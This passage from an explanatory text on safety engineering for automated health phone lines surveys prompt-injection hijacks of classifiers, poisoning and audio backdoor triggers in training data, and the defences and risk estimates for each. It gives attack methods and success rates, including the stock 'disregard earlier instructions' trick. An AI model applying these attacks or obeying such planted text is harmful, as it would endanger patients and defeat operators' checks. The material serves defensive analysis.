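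Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, measured how often this happens. Five models sorted news articles into four topics. The researchers added a note that presented a wrong topic as already verified, then tried a version that also claimed certainty. The table shows how many of about 190 articles were assigned the wrong topic given in the note.

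| Model | Plain note | Note that claims certainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna (LLM) | 60% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 (LLM) | 26% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (LLM) | 23% | 100% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 (decision model) | 1% | 74% |
| Jev (decision model) | 7% | 11% |

A fallback for low confidence scores gave little protection. Its threshold was set to flag about 5% of normal articles. On the three LLMs, it missed 36–73% of the successful plain notes and 95–100% of the successful notes that claimed certainty. An attacker can write such a note without access to the model.

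An attack can succeed without containing a command. In tests by Hu and colleagues, direct commands reversed 92.0% of Jev's correct decisions, and a flawed argument for a wrong answer reversed 77.2%. The rate across all twelve methods was 46.3%. Without further adjustment, the same attacks reversed 34.0–51.7% of correct decisions on eight open decision models.

Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, got a very different result with the same version of Jev. They planted instructions in 510 cases where an agent had to choose its next action, and Jev picked the attacker's action in only 1.8% of them. After 24 rounds of adjustment using Jev's published probabilities, the rate was only 3.5%. Telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions, a familiar trick against chatbots, weakened the attack.

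The methods probably explain much of the difference. Hu and colleagues had an LLM write new attacks for each question and allowed it up to 96 attempts for commands and arguments. Wu and Lim rearranged a fixed set of phrases, and their planted text asked for an action that conflicted with the user's request. They found that an attack was more likely to succeed if Jev had been undecided or if the attacker controlled most of the text. When neither was true, 1 of 468 attacks succeeded. A caller to a health line controls the whole utterance, so Wu and Lim's low overall success rate may not apply there.

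### Corrupted training data

Many services retrain their models on logged conversations, which lets outsiders influence the models. An attacker adds examples that pair a trigger, such as a particular phrase or a faint sound, with a wrong label. The retrained model then behaves normally until the trigger appears, so it can pass the usual tests.

In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), the attacker contributes 3% of the training examples and has no access to the model. If the follow-up line retrained on 5,000 utterances, 3% would be 150. A smaller share might also work, since 3% is just the rate in that experiment.

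The attacker also needs to control the labels. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) considers two people who contribute conversations together, one playing the user and the other the expert. An innocent user can later activate the backdoor with an ordinary phrase. On the follow-up line, a caller supplies the utterance, and a trained member of staff can supply the label. But if the service saves effort by treating the caller's "yes" to a read-back as proof that the label was right, the caller can influence the label too.

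Speech recognisers are vulnerable too. In *GhostWord*, Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues (2026) added faint sounds over single words in training recordings and changed those words in the transcripts. Recognisers trained on this data could then transcribe "denied" as "allowed" when the sound was played over it. The attack worked 89.3% of the time on average, in tests that mainly used audio files.

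Older attacks of this kind replaced whole transcripts with the same sentence, so filtering out repeated transcripts stopped them completely. That filter had no effect on GhostWord. Methods that try to make a corrupted model forget the trigger cut the attack's success rate to 29.1%, but they raised the word error rate on normal speech from 21.5% to 45.0%. Keeping bad data out, or going back to an older copy of the model, is much better than repairing a corrupted one.

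### Which defences help

Input checks look for attacks before the classifier reads the text. Campellone and colleagues trained the off-topic filter for the generative version of Woebot on examples that included commands aimed at the LLM. Testers then posed as 42 invented patients and found no violations of the safety rules. However, those patients had low mood and negative thoughts but no reason to attack the system, so the test is weak evidence of how it would handle a determined attacker.

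The filter in *RerouteGuard* caught every attack in its tests and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of normal queries. At 4% per call, the follow-up line would wrongly flag 4,000 calls a year. Filters that look for strange text are less useful, because Shafran and colleagues could make their attacks read naturally. A filter that looks for commands may also miss a flawed argument that contains none. For audio, the defence in *Piggybacking on Perception* separates overlapping voices and compares them. It detected up to 96% of attacks but raised more false alarms when many people were talking.

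Any utterance that an input check rejects should still go to the disclosure detector, in case it also reports a real danger.

Designers can also tell the model which text to distrust. Yao and colleagues found that a two-sentence warning stopped every note that claimed certainty on Microsoft-Decision-1, but barely affected those notes on the three LLMs. Marking where the article began and ended, and adding explicit rules, worked much better on the LLMs. When the rules were in the part of the request reserved for developers, the notes' success rate fell to 1–3%. On GPT-6 Luna, placing the same rules after the question left the rate at 33%, and a note written to defeat the markers succeeded 89% of the time. Moving the rules to the developers' part cut that note's success rate to 4%.

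Renaming the labels so that an attacker can't ask for one by name is less reliable. *Semantics as a Shield* (Li and Shan, 2025) tested this on film reviews with nine model configurations. Labels such as "good" and "bad" did better on average than the original "positive" and "negative" in only three of them.

A second classifier helps only if it fails in different ways from the first. When a note claiming certainty fooled one of Yao and colleagues' LLMs, a second LLM chose the same wrong topic 99–100% of the time. Asking the first LLM again in different words didn't help either. Jev chose the same wrong topic in only 10–12% of cases. With Jev as the second check, 22 of 192 successful attacks on Kimi K3 still got through, compared with nearly all when the second check was another LLM. But Jev and GPT-6 Luna disagreed on 6% of normal articles, which alone exceeded the 5% limit on false alarms.

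Disagreement between two recognisers may also reveal a misleading input. In the voice assistant demonstration, Zoom transcribed the same conversation without the planted instruction. On the follow-up line, an alarm from either classifier should be enough to bring in a nurse, but both should have to agree before any action that could do harm.

If a planted sound changes "bleeding" to "no bleeding", the patient can object when the system reads the answer back for confirmation, and answering by keypad bypasses the speech recogniser. Confirmation doesn't help when the patient is the one misleading the system, because they will confirm the false answer. A request for stronger painkillers therefore needs a check against the medical record and a decision by a clinician. An abusive partner holding the phone can also press the keys, so the hospital needs another chance to speak to the patient alone.

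Rate limits make it harder to search for an attack by trial and error. On a sample of Hu and colleagues' questions, a single attempt reversed 13.1% of decisions, while repeated attempts reversed 43.2%. Hiding confidence scores from users also helps, since attackers can use them to tell whether they are getting closer. Neither measure stops a note that works the first time or an attack that someone prepared on a downloaded model.

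Attackers can also overload the people who review doubtful cases. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, Hu and colleagues' attacks sent human reviewers 41.3% of the decisions that Jev would otherwise have settled automatically. Of the decisions Jev still settled, 23.5% were wrong. Limiting how many reviews one account can trigger would contain the overload, but the limit must not cut off a distressed patient who calls repeatedly.

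To protect the training data, a service can have staff label the examples, limit how many come from any one caller, and record where each came from. It should also test every retrained model on old disclosures that outsiders can't alter. This would catch a general loss of recall, but not a trigger that isn't in the test examples.

### Attack compared with ordinary error

Most patients who answer questions about a wound have no reason to mislead the software. The rules-based Woebot often misunderstood users in the 2023 trial, even though they had nothing to gain from confusing it. For a wound-care service, recognizing ordinary speech better will usually prevent more harm than protecting better against planted sounds.

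The follow-up line already misses 50 of 500 disclosures a year by accident. Attacks on individual calls would have to suppress 1 in 10 disclosures to match that. It seems unlikely that so many patients would have an attacker beside the phone playing specially prepared sounds through a loudspeaker. Relatives listening in seem much more likely, so a service that asks about abuse should plan for them first.

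A single attack on shared data could do more damage. Suppose a corrupted update made the detector ignore any disclosure containing a common phrase, and 1 in 10 of the disclosures it now finds contained that phrase. The line would miss another 45 disclosures a year, for a total of 95, and the attacker would not have to take part in any of those calls.

People's motive to trick a system also depends on what it can do. Few people would try to trick a phone line that only arranges calls from a nurse. If the hospital later lets the same line approve repeat prescriptions or move patients up a waiting list, some callers will have a reason to try, even though the classifier hasn't changed. The designers should repeat their attack tests whenever they add an action or replace a model.

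## Estimating how much risk remains

A service can estimate the residual risk of a fixed-output system by taking the number of times people use it in a year and multiplying by the share of cases that continue through each step toward harm. The estimate can be several times too low if two safeguards fail for the same reason, or if one of those shares comes from a test with too few real cases.

### From calls to harm

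The invented surgical follow-up line misses 50 of the 500 disclosures in its 100,000 yearly calls. Suppose two barriers could still catch them. Before each call ends, a read-back program searches the transcript for remarks that got no response and plays an approved question, such as "You mentioned a problem at home. Would you like to speak to a nurse about it?" The program catches 80% of the missed disclosures. The next day, nurses read the transcripts of a random 10% of calls and notice 90% of the missed disclosures in those transcripts.

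| Step | Share that goes on | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in a year | – | 100,000 |
| The patient discloses something | 1 in 200 | 500 |
| The recogniser or detector misses it | 10% | 50 |
| The read-back fails | 20% | 10 |
| The review fails | 91% | 9.1 |
| Serious harm follows | 1 in 10 | 0.9 |

The review covers 10% of disclosures and catches 90% of those, or 9% of the total. It misses the other 91%, about 9 disclosures a year.

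The chance that harm follows is usually the least reliable number in the chain, because a service seldom learns what happened to people whose disclosures nobody noticed. It also averages very different cases, since a mild rash and a plan for suicide each count as one disclosure. It is better to work through the chain separately for each kind of disclosure, and for other hazards such as a wrong dose, before ranking them in a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity.

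*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds when people multiply cautious figures, so using one at every step makes the result far too high. If four rates could each be double the best guess, multiplying the four upper limits gives 16 times the product of the best guesses, although all four rates are unlikely to be that high at once. A team can instead multiply its best guesses, then change one at a time to see which affects the result most.

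### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the failure rates assumes that the barriers fail independently. But suppose 20 of the 50 missed disclosures never reached the transcript because the patient murmured or a television drowned out the words. The read-back program and the nurses both rely on the transcript, so neither can catch those 20.

Missing from the transcript: 20 × 1 × 1 = 20

In the transcript but not detected: 30 × 0.2 × 0.91 = 5.46

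About 25 disclosures now go unnoticed instead of 9. A team that tested both barriers with typed sentences would have measured the 80% and the 90% correctly but still reached the wrong total, because typed sentences never pass through the recogniser. The team would need to measure each barrier on the cases that got past everything before it. Measured this way, the read-back catches only 24 of all 50 missed disclosures, or 48%.

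The shared cause also changes which improvement is worth paying for.

| Change to the line | Left if barriers are independent | Left with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 25 |
| Nurses read every transcript | 1 | 21 |
| Nurses listen to every recording instead | 1 | 3 |
| Every caller gets a keypad question that catches half of what is left | 5 | 13 |

Reading ten times as many transcripts looks like an excellent investment until the team allows for the words that are missing from them.

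Many services choose calls for review because the detector was unsure about them, so reviewers never see its confident errors. Suppose the detector was unsure about 10 of the 50 missed disclosures and confidently scored the other 40 close to zero. Nurses who read the least certain tenth of calls would catch 9 of the 10 but none of the other 40, and might conclude that the detector has trouble only with unclear remarks. A random tenth would include only four or five of the 50. A service still needs some random review to find confident errors, even though it catches fewer disclosures per hour.

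A second model is a weaker safeguard than its own error rate suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLMs tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims and reports a correlation of 0.25 between their errors. If two detectors each miss a share m of disclosures and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

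m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With m = 0.1 and ρ = 0.25, the pair would miss 0.01 + 0.0225 = 3.25% of disclosures, or about 16 of the line's 500. It would miss 5 if the two detectors' errors were independent, and one detector alone would miss 50. The correlation could be higher or lower for disclosures, since neither study tested disclosures.

A barrier can also add errors. *Evaluation of Routine Clinical Deployment of an Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Assistant* (Higham, Sideri and colleagues, 2026) covers Dora's first months of routine use at two NHS hospital trusts, where Ufonia's staff checked at least 10% of the calls. Dora flagged one call as a potential concern after the patient asked about sensitivity to light, but a human reviewer changed the result to "no concerns". The patient had a fragment of the old lens left in the eye and later went to hospital with new symptoms. If staff on the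 follow-up line wrongly closed 2% of its 450 correct alarms a year, they would add 9 unnoticed disclosures.

### What a test with no misses can prove

Suppose a team tests a detector on n real disclosures and it misses none. The true miss rate, p, could still be above zero. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

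(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. Any miss rate above 3/n would have produced at least one miss in n trials more than 95% of the time. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients, because some surgeons were claiming complication rates of zero.

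To show that the detector misses fewer than 1% of disclosures, the team must test it on about 300 disclosures and find no misses. At 1 disclosure in 200 calls, that takes about 60,000 ordinary calls, or more than seven months of the line's traffic. People must find the disclosures without the detector's help, since the calls it flags contain no misses by definition. At two minutes a transcript, reading 60,000 calls takes 2,000 hours. To find disclosures that the recogniser transcribed wrongly or left out, people would have to listen to the recordings, which takes longer still.

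Even a good detector may fail this test. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 disclosures without a miss. After one miss, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the team needs about 475 disclosures to make the same claim.

Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* how far clean results should shift belief from a harm rate of 1% to one of 0.5%. After 138 clean trials, the odds in favour of the lower rate double, and after 458 they are ten times as high. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, even 520 clean trials multiply the odds by only 1.3. Clean tests therefore provide much weaker evidence about rare failures than about common ones.

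All these calculations treat the cases as independent. Three hundred disclosures from 30 patients who each called ten times contain less information than 300 from different patients.

Auditing a random sample of calls gives an estimate of how many disclosures a line already in use misses, but the range will be wide. Suppose nurses review 5,000 of the year's 98,555 calls that raised no alarm and find three disclosures. That implies about 59 missed disclosures a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 12 to 173. If the detector found 450 disclosures that year, its recall could be from 72% to 97%.

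### Enriched test sets and simulated callers

Few teams have the resources to search 60,000 calls, so they use substitutes such as an enriched test set, which contains far more disclosures than ordinary traffic, perhaps 300 in 600 calls. Teams can measure recall on this set with much less work, but they must recalculate precision using the real frequency of disclosures.

The source of the 300 disclosures can bias the estimate. Those found in old records are the ones a person or program noticed, and callers to a crisis line often state their problem openly. Suppose a detector misses 1% of plain statements and 40% of hints. On a test set with 90% plain statements, it misses 4.9% of disclosures. If half the real callers only hint, it misses 20.5%. Reporting the two rates separately would let a hospital calculate its own miss rate, provided it knows what share of its patients only hint.

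Simulated callers are actors, staff or language models that play patients. They can make thousands of calls overnight and describe emergencies that a hospital receives once in several years. But 10,000 simulated calls based on 12 scripts are mostly evidence about those scripts, so the rule of three does not apply to them as it would to calls from 10,000 patients.

*Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* reports such a test of the Dutch version of Dora. A bilingual clinician acted out 12 scripted scenarios in Dutch and English, and both versions correctly identified redness, pain, floaters and flashing lights every time. In the first-week calls to 100 real patients, Dora found new floaters in only four of the six who reported them. It failed to capture the other two patients' first answers and asked again, as its designers intended, and both then said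 no. Patients may take a repeated question as a sign that their first answer was wrong, and a scripted test misses this because the actor gives the same answer both times.

Simulated calls are better at finding failures than at showing how rare they are. Kaur gives an illustrative set of attacks that would make 90% of unsafe systems fail, along with 10% of safe ones. Passing it once is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean trials of an ordinary test with a harm rate of 0.1%. A team therefore learns more from a few scripts that a poor detector would probably fail than from thousands that almost any detector would pass.

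### Dora's accuracy

Dora's makers have published the kind of data needed for a layered estimate. Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2024) tested the first version, Dora R1, in *Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant*. They recruited 225 patients after routine cataract surgery at two hospital trusts, in London and Oxford, between September 2021 and January 2022. An eye doctor listened to each patient's call with Dora and decided, without seeing Dora's decision, whether the patient needed further review. The team could compare the two decisions for 195 patients.

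| | Doctor: review | Doctor: discharge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora: review | 60 | 18 | 78 |
| Dora: discharge | 4 | 113 | 117 |
| Total | 64 | 131 | 195 |

Dora correctly identified 60 of the 64 patients who needed review, a sensitivity of 94% (95% confidence interval 85% to 98%). It correctly discharged 113 of the 131 patients who did not need review, a specificity of 86% (79% to 92%).

The remaining risk at a hospital depends on the prevalence, meaning the share of patients who need review. Prevalence in the study was 33%, which is high because patients counted as needing review if the doctors simply wanted another look at them. Higham and colleagues cite audits that found complications after 6.3% to 11.4% of cataract operations, so the table also shows a prevalence of 10%. The ranges in the table are calculated from the ends of the study's confidence intervals.

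| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 33%, as in the study | Prevalence 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct referrals | 308 | 94 |
| Missed referrals | 21 (6–50) | 6 (2–15) |
| Needless referrals | 92 (57–140) | 124 (76–188) |

The 10% column assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They might change, because patients with real complications may describe their symptoms more clearly than patients a doctor wants to see just in case.

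A missed referral does not always injure the patient. Clinicians phoned the four patients whom Dora would have discharged against the doctor's judgement, and none needed further review. But four cases are far too few to rely on. Even if half of all such patients needed further review, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the four did.

No patient in the study had an infection inside the eye or a retinal detachment, the complications that most urgently need treatment, so the 94% does not directly measure whether Dora would catch them. Sensitivity to vision problems was lower, at 67% (35% to 90%), and Meinert and colleagues thought the yes-or-no question had made it hard for patients to describe mixed symptoms. Most disagreements came from misunderstood or wrongly transcribed answers, such as "no, yes".

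Other features of the study could make Dora seem to perform better than it would elsewhere. Only 225 of 767 suitable patients joined, and the study left out people with hearing loss, cognitive difficulties or limited English. Both supervising doctors were affiliated with Ufonia, and the team had only one doctor's opinion on each call.

Comparing Dora with a doctor who hears the same call also misses failures they share, because neither can act on a problem that the patient doesn't mention. Of the 117 patients whom Dora would have discharged, 11 later needed an unexpected change in treatment, and the supervising doctor had discharged all 11 as well. In the Dutch study, four weeks after surgery, Dora and the clinician who reviewed its calls both passed four patients whose treatment changed at the hospital visit. Three of the four had no symptoms. The Dutch team also compared Dora with a separate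 telephone consultation one week after surgery. Sensitivity was 100%, but only one patient had a real concern, so the confidence interval ran from 21% to 100%. Dora needlessly referred 50 of the other 86 patients.

Routine NHS use has provided data on more patients but weaker evidence about how often Dora misses a problem. In the 1,213 completed calls that Higham and colleagues tabulate, Dora R2 reported no concerns for 767 patients and potential concerns for 446. Only 75 of those 446 reports (17%) were correct, so there were 306 needless referrals per 1,000 calls. That is more than double the rate expected from the R1 study, partly because Dora also refers anyone whose question it can't answer. Within two weeks, 4 of the 767 patients with no reported concerns needed an unexpected change in treatment.

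Higham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent check from which to calculate sensitivity. The 75 correct alarms covered 95% of the 79 patients known to need help, but hospital staff saw or telephoned only 120 of the 767 patients during the following three months. The 79 therefore leaves out any patients whose problems nobody found or who went to another hospital.

Even so, Dora has better evidence behind it than most AI in cataract care. *Artificial intelligence across the cataract care continuum* (Tjokrovonco, Kartasasmita and colleagues, 2026) assessed 181 studies, and only two had tested a finished model on new patients at more than one centre. *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care* (Jukić, Pavan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that calls like Dora's may replace selected routine contacts but not follow-up in general, and the figures support that narrower use.

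### Answering only when confident

The follow-up line's fallback rule is an example of selective classification, in which a system answers only when its confidence score is above a threshold, θ. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The figures below are invented and cover 1,000 utterances.

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Selective risk | Sent to the fallback |
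|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 900 | 45 | 5% | 100 |
| 0.8 | 700 | 14 | 2% | 300 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 4 | 1% | 600 |

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who showed in 1970 how the best threshold depends on how bad it is not to answer. If playing a wrong message is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary call from a nurse, the line should bring in a nurse whenever the chance of error is above 1 in 50. This rule works only if the scores are calibrated.

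A team can also set the threshold from labelled examples. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) writes the goal as

P(label is wrong | confidence > θ) ≤ α

where α is the highest error rate the team will accept. The method picks the smallest θ that meets the limit on the examples, because a smaller θ lets the system answer more often. With α at 2%, the table gives a threshold of 0.8. The true risk may be slightly higher, since the team chose the threshold on the same examples that it used to measure the risk, so a formal guarantee needs an allowance for this.

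A limit on the average error can be useless when disclosures are rare. If fewer than 1% of inputs are disclosures, a detector that never raises an alarm would meet a 1% limit. The team therefore needs a separate limit on the share of disclosures the detector misses.

A limit on false alarms has the opposite weakness. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026) tested alarms for changes in a speaker's emotions. With thresholds set for those alarms, the average risk stayed within the limit in all 12 combinations of dataset, model and limit, but the system missed most of the changes. A crisis detector built that way would send nurses few alarms and miss most patients in crisis.

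### Conformal sets of intents

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible labels instead of one, with a guarantee that the list will include the right label in a chosen share of cases. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2024) applies it to chatbots.

The team starts with a calibration set of n labelled utterances that the classifier did not train on. Each utterance's score is 1 minus the softmax share that the classifier gave to the correct intent, so higher scores mean worse predictions. To include the correct intent 95% of the time with n = 999, the team takes the 950th lowest score, because (999 + 1) × 0.95 = 950. If that score is 0.70, the system lists every intent with a softmax share of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30 for each new utterance.

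The guarantee assumes that the new utterance comes from the same source as the other 999, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. Its score is then equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 ranked positions, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than the 950th calibration score. Whenever that happens, the right intent is on the list. The guarantee holds even if the classifier's confidence scores are badly calibrated, though a poor classifier will produce long lists.

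On the follow-up line, a patient might say, "It's wet again." If the classifier gives 0.48 to "wound is wet from the shower", 0.41 to "wound is leaking" and 0.11 to "asks about the dressing", the list contains the first two intents, and the line can play an approved question that asks which one the patient means. If the list had only one intent, the line would reply directly, and if it were too long, the line would transfer the patient to a person. Den Hengst and colleagues had a language model write the questions, but they note that fixed questions or templates would also work.

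Across the datasets, the lists contained the right intent at about the target rate, but their length varied a great deal. On a public set of requests with 12 intents, nearly every list had a single entry and 99% contained the right intent. On real Dutch messages to a bank, with 61 intents and a target of 90%, only 25% of lists had one entry and 11% were too long to use. For the remaining 64%, the system would have had to ask a question with three or four options on average, which would be tiring on the telephone.

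The guarantee does not cover out-of-scope inputs, because the right intent for them is not on any list. The message about a swollen calf, with a share of 0.95 for "asks about the dressing", would produce a list containing only that intent. On one dataset, the method's F1 score for detecting out-of-scope inputs was 0.07, and it rose to 0.91 only after the team tuned the method on out-of-scope examples.

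The promise is also an average over all inputs. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) reports that image classifiers can do well on average and still fail on particular classes. A service can calibrate on disclosures alone, but to promise that it will flag 99% of them, it needs at least 99 in the calibration set, which takes about 20,000 ordinary calls to collect. With exactly 99, the most obscure one sets the threshold, so a single strange hint could make the detector flag almost everything. The 99% is also an average over all the calibration sets the service might have collected, so an unlucky set can produce a detector that flags less than 99% of disclosures.

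### When callers or wording change

Selective and conformal methods both assume that future inputs resemble the labelled examples. When they don't, a conformal method's lists of possible answers can omit the right one most of the time. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested conformal versions of five models that predict chronic kidney disease, with lists meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. On patients from the original dataset, the lists contained it 80% to 98% of the time. On a different group of patients, chosen as a stress test, the figure was at most 25% for every model.

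A change in the mix of callers is enough to break the promise, as *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains. Suppose the lists include the right intent for 97% of native speakers and 77% of other callers. If nine callers in ten are native speakers, the average is

0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%

At a second hospital where four in ten callers are not native speakers, the same software would have an accuracy of 0.6 × 97% + 0.4 × 77% = 89%. The error rate more than doubles, although accuracy for each group is unchanged.

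The hospital can also change the inputs by editing an approved message. "Have you had any pain?" mostly gets a yes or a no, while "How has the pain been?" gets answers such as "up and down". A clinician might approve the second question as a kinder version of the first, without realising that the classifier's threshold was set using answers to the old wording.

Confidence scores may not reveal the change. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested selective classifiers on altered images and on cancer images from a different hospital system. As the inputs moved further from the training data, declining to answer became less effective at removing the difficult cases. The fallback on a follow-up line could likewise fail to trigger while more of the line's answers went wrong.

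The supplier can also break the assumption by changing how the model runs, for example by storing its numbers less precisely to save memory. According to *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026), such a change removes the justification for the guarantee. The lists may become better, worse or stay much the same, so the service has to measure them again.

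Software can check for some of these changes. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor that compares a classifier's recent scores with its earlier ones. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap, at any value, between the share of recent scores below that value and the share of earlier scores below it. After an alarm, the system gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new inputs in order to repair its conformal lists, but this often failed in the tests.

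Such a monitor can barely detect changes in rare disclosures. If 1 call in 200 contains a disclosure, a change in the score of every disclosure would move the statistic by at most about 0.005. Chance alone can easily produce gaps of up to 0.06 between two samples of 1,000 calls. Testing each update on old disclosures can catch a fall in recall that the software caused, and it also helps against corrupted training data. But old recordings can't show how new callers talk, so when the patients or the questions change, staff also need to label a new random sample of calls and reset the thresholds.

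## Building a safety case around learned input components

Before a hospital switches on an automated phone line, it needs reasons to believe the estimate of how many patients the line will fail. A safety case sets out those reasons in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Oil, nuclear and rail companies relied on safety cases long before health services did.

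### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the detector misses at most 2% of disclosures". The evidence might be a test in which the detector found 98% of disclosures. The argument explains why that test supports the claim, for example because the recordings came from the same kinds of patients that the telephone service will call. Without the argument, a reader can't tell whether a detector that scores well on typed sentences will also work on phone calls.

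Engineers often diagram the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the University of York developed because written safety cases had grown too long to manage. These examples come from the invented surgical follow-up line.

| GSN element | Shape | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The line is acceptably safe for calls after minor surgery |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue that the hospital controls each known hazard |
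| Context | Rounded rectangle | Adults who speak English and went home the same day |
| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Report of a test on 300 recorded disclosures |
| Undeveloped goal | Rectangle with a hollow diamond below | The detector works for callers who stammer |

In the diagram above, arrows with solid heads lead from a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads lead to its context. The whole argument applies only within that context. If the hospital starts calling the parents of children who have had surgery, the diagram can't be used to judge whether the line is safe for them.

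### Five claims for a fixed-output system

The top goal for the follow-up line rests on five claims.

| Claim | Supporting evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The line can send only approved messages | A check that compares each outgoing message with the library, and tests that try to get other text past it | One unapproved message in the logs |
| Each message is acceptable in every situation that can lead to it | Clinicians' judgements of each message against each kind of situation, including those where the label is wrong | A situation in which an approved message does harm |
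| The learned components err within stated limits | Tests on real calls that the developers never used, with separate results for disclosures and for groups of callers | An audit that finds more errors than the limit allows |
| The barriers catch enough of the remaining errors | Tests of each barrier on the cases that got past everything before it | Errors that reach patients more often than planned |
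| Monitoring and change control keep the other claims true | Random audits, test results for every update, and a rehearsed return to the previous version | An update that nobody retested |

A fixed library shows only that the line sends approved messages, and only while software enforces that restriction. Tessa's operator ended that enforcement with a single upgrade. The library also makes it possible to check whether the messages are acceptable, but doesn't guarantee that they are.

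Taken literally, the claim about acceptable messages is false for almost any health line, because a wrong label can cause the system to send "Some redness is normal" to a patient with an infected eye. The team can rewrite the message, or record the combination as dangerous and rely on error limits and barriers to make it rare. If, for example, clinicians judge 1,200 combinations of message and situation and find 60 dangerous, the team needs to limit the classification errors that lead to those 60. It probably doesn't need a limit for errors such as confusing a question about parking with one about visiting hours.

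The limits should follow from the harm the hospital is prepared to accept. Let m be the share of disclosures that the learned components miss and b the share of those misses that the barriers also fail to catch. If the line receives 500 disclosures a year and the hospital will accept at most 5 that nobody notices, then

500 × m × b ≤ 5

If the barriers catch half of the misses, b is 0.5 and m can be at most 0.02. The recogniser and detector together then need 98% recall, measured against what patients said, not against the transcript. If a team instead chose 90% because it sounded high, without deciding how many patients it was willing to miss, the recogniser and detector would miss 50 disclosures and the barriers would have to catch 45 of them.

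### Hinata's information flows

Aftab built a safety case for Hinata, the NHS cataract follow-up agent, which asks about five symptoms and decides whether to refer the patient back to the hospital. Aftab had access to the agent's source code, design documents and earlier hazard logs, and joined workshops with the development team.

The analysis used SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a method that follows information through a system. The analyst draws the information flows, then works backwards from the outputs. At each flow, the analyst uses five guidewords to ask what would happen if the information never arrived (omission), arrived when it should not (commission), came early, came late or had the wrong content (value).

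| Flow in Hinata | Guideword | What goes wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom details | Omission | A slot stays empty | Incomplete automated decision |
| Intent classification | Value | The classifier picks the wrong intent | Wrong automated decision |
| Final decision | Early | The software decides before it has every answer | Wrong automated decision |
| Speech recognition | Late | The transcript is slow to arrive | The patient waits |
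| Supervisor's screen | Value | The screen shows words the patient didn't say | The human decision may be wrong |

Most of the failures that could endanger a patient began in intent classification or slot extraction. The published tables mark commission as "N/A" for the flow that produces Hinata's replies. On a line with fixed replies, a central danger is that the system plays reassurance to a patient who should not hear it. The "value" entry for an incorrect response covers part of this, but a separate commission entry would have made the analyst consider messages that fit no question the patient asked.

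Aftab condensed the findings into a hazard log, which is a running list of hazards with their causes and ratings.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Under-referral: Hinata does not send back a patient who needs review | Low | Major |
| Over-referral: Hinata sends back a patient who is recovering well | Low | Minor |
| Late referral | Low | Major |
| Patient misidentification | Low | Major |

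Developers and clinicians rated severity by the worst plausible outcome. Under-referral could delay treatment for a detached retina, causing the patient to lose much of their sight. Over-referral causes worry and uses clinic time.

That ranking supports a system that refers patients in uncertain cases, but over-referral is rated one patient at a time. If a service making 100,000 calls a year sent 10% of patients back needlessly, it would create 10,000 extra appointments, and patients with real complications might wait longer as a result. Over-referral can therefore cause late referral, which is rated as major in the same log.

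### The 90% requirements

The safety case sets three performance requirements for Hinata's language understanding model:

- at least 90% overall accuracy in identifying intents
- at least 90% recall on critical intents
- at least 90% accuracy in detecting out-of-scope utterances

With 90% recall, the classifier can miss one in ten critical statements, on top of any the speech recogniser has already lost. To reduce that to one in 1,000, the later barriers would have to catch 99% of the misses. Aftab replies that the thresholds apply to a single component, and that validation steps, fallbacks and confirmation by the patient deal with the remaining errors. This is a reasonable design, but the safety argument then depends mainly on the barriers, and the thesis gives no measured catch rate for any of them.

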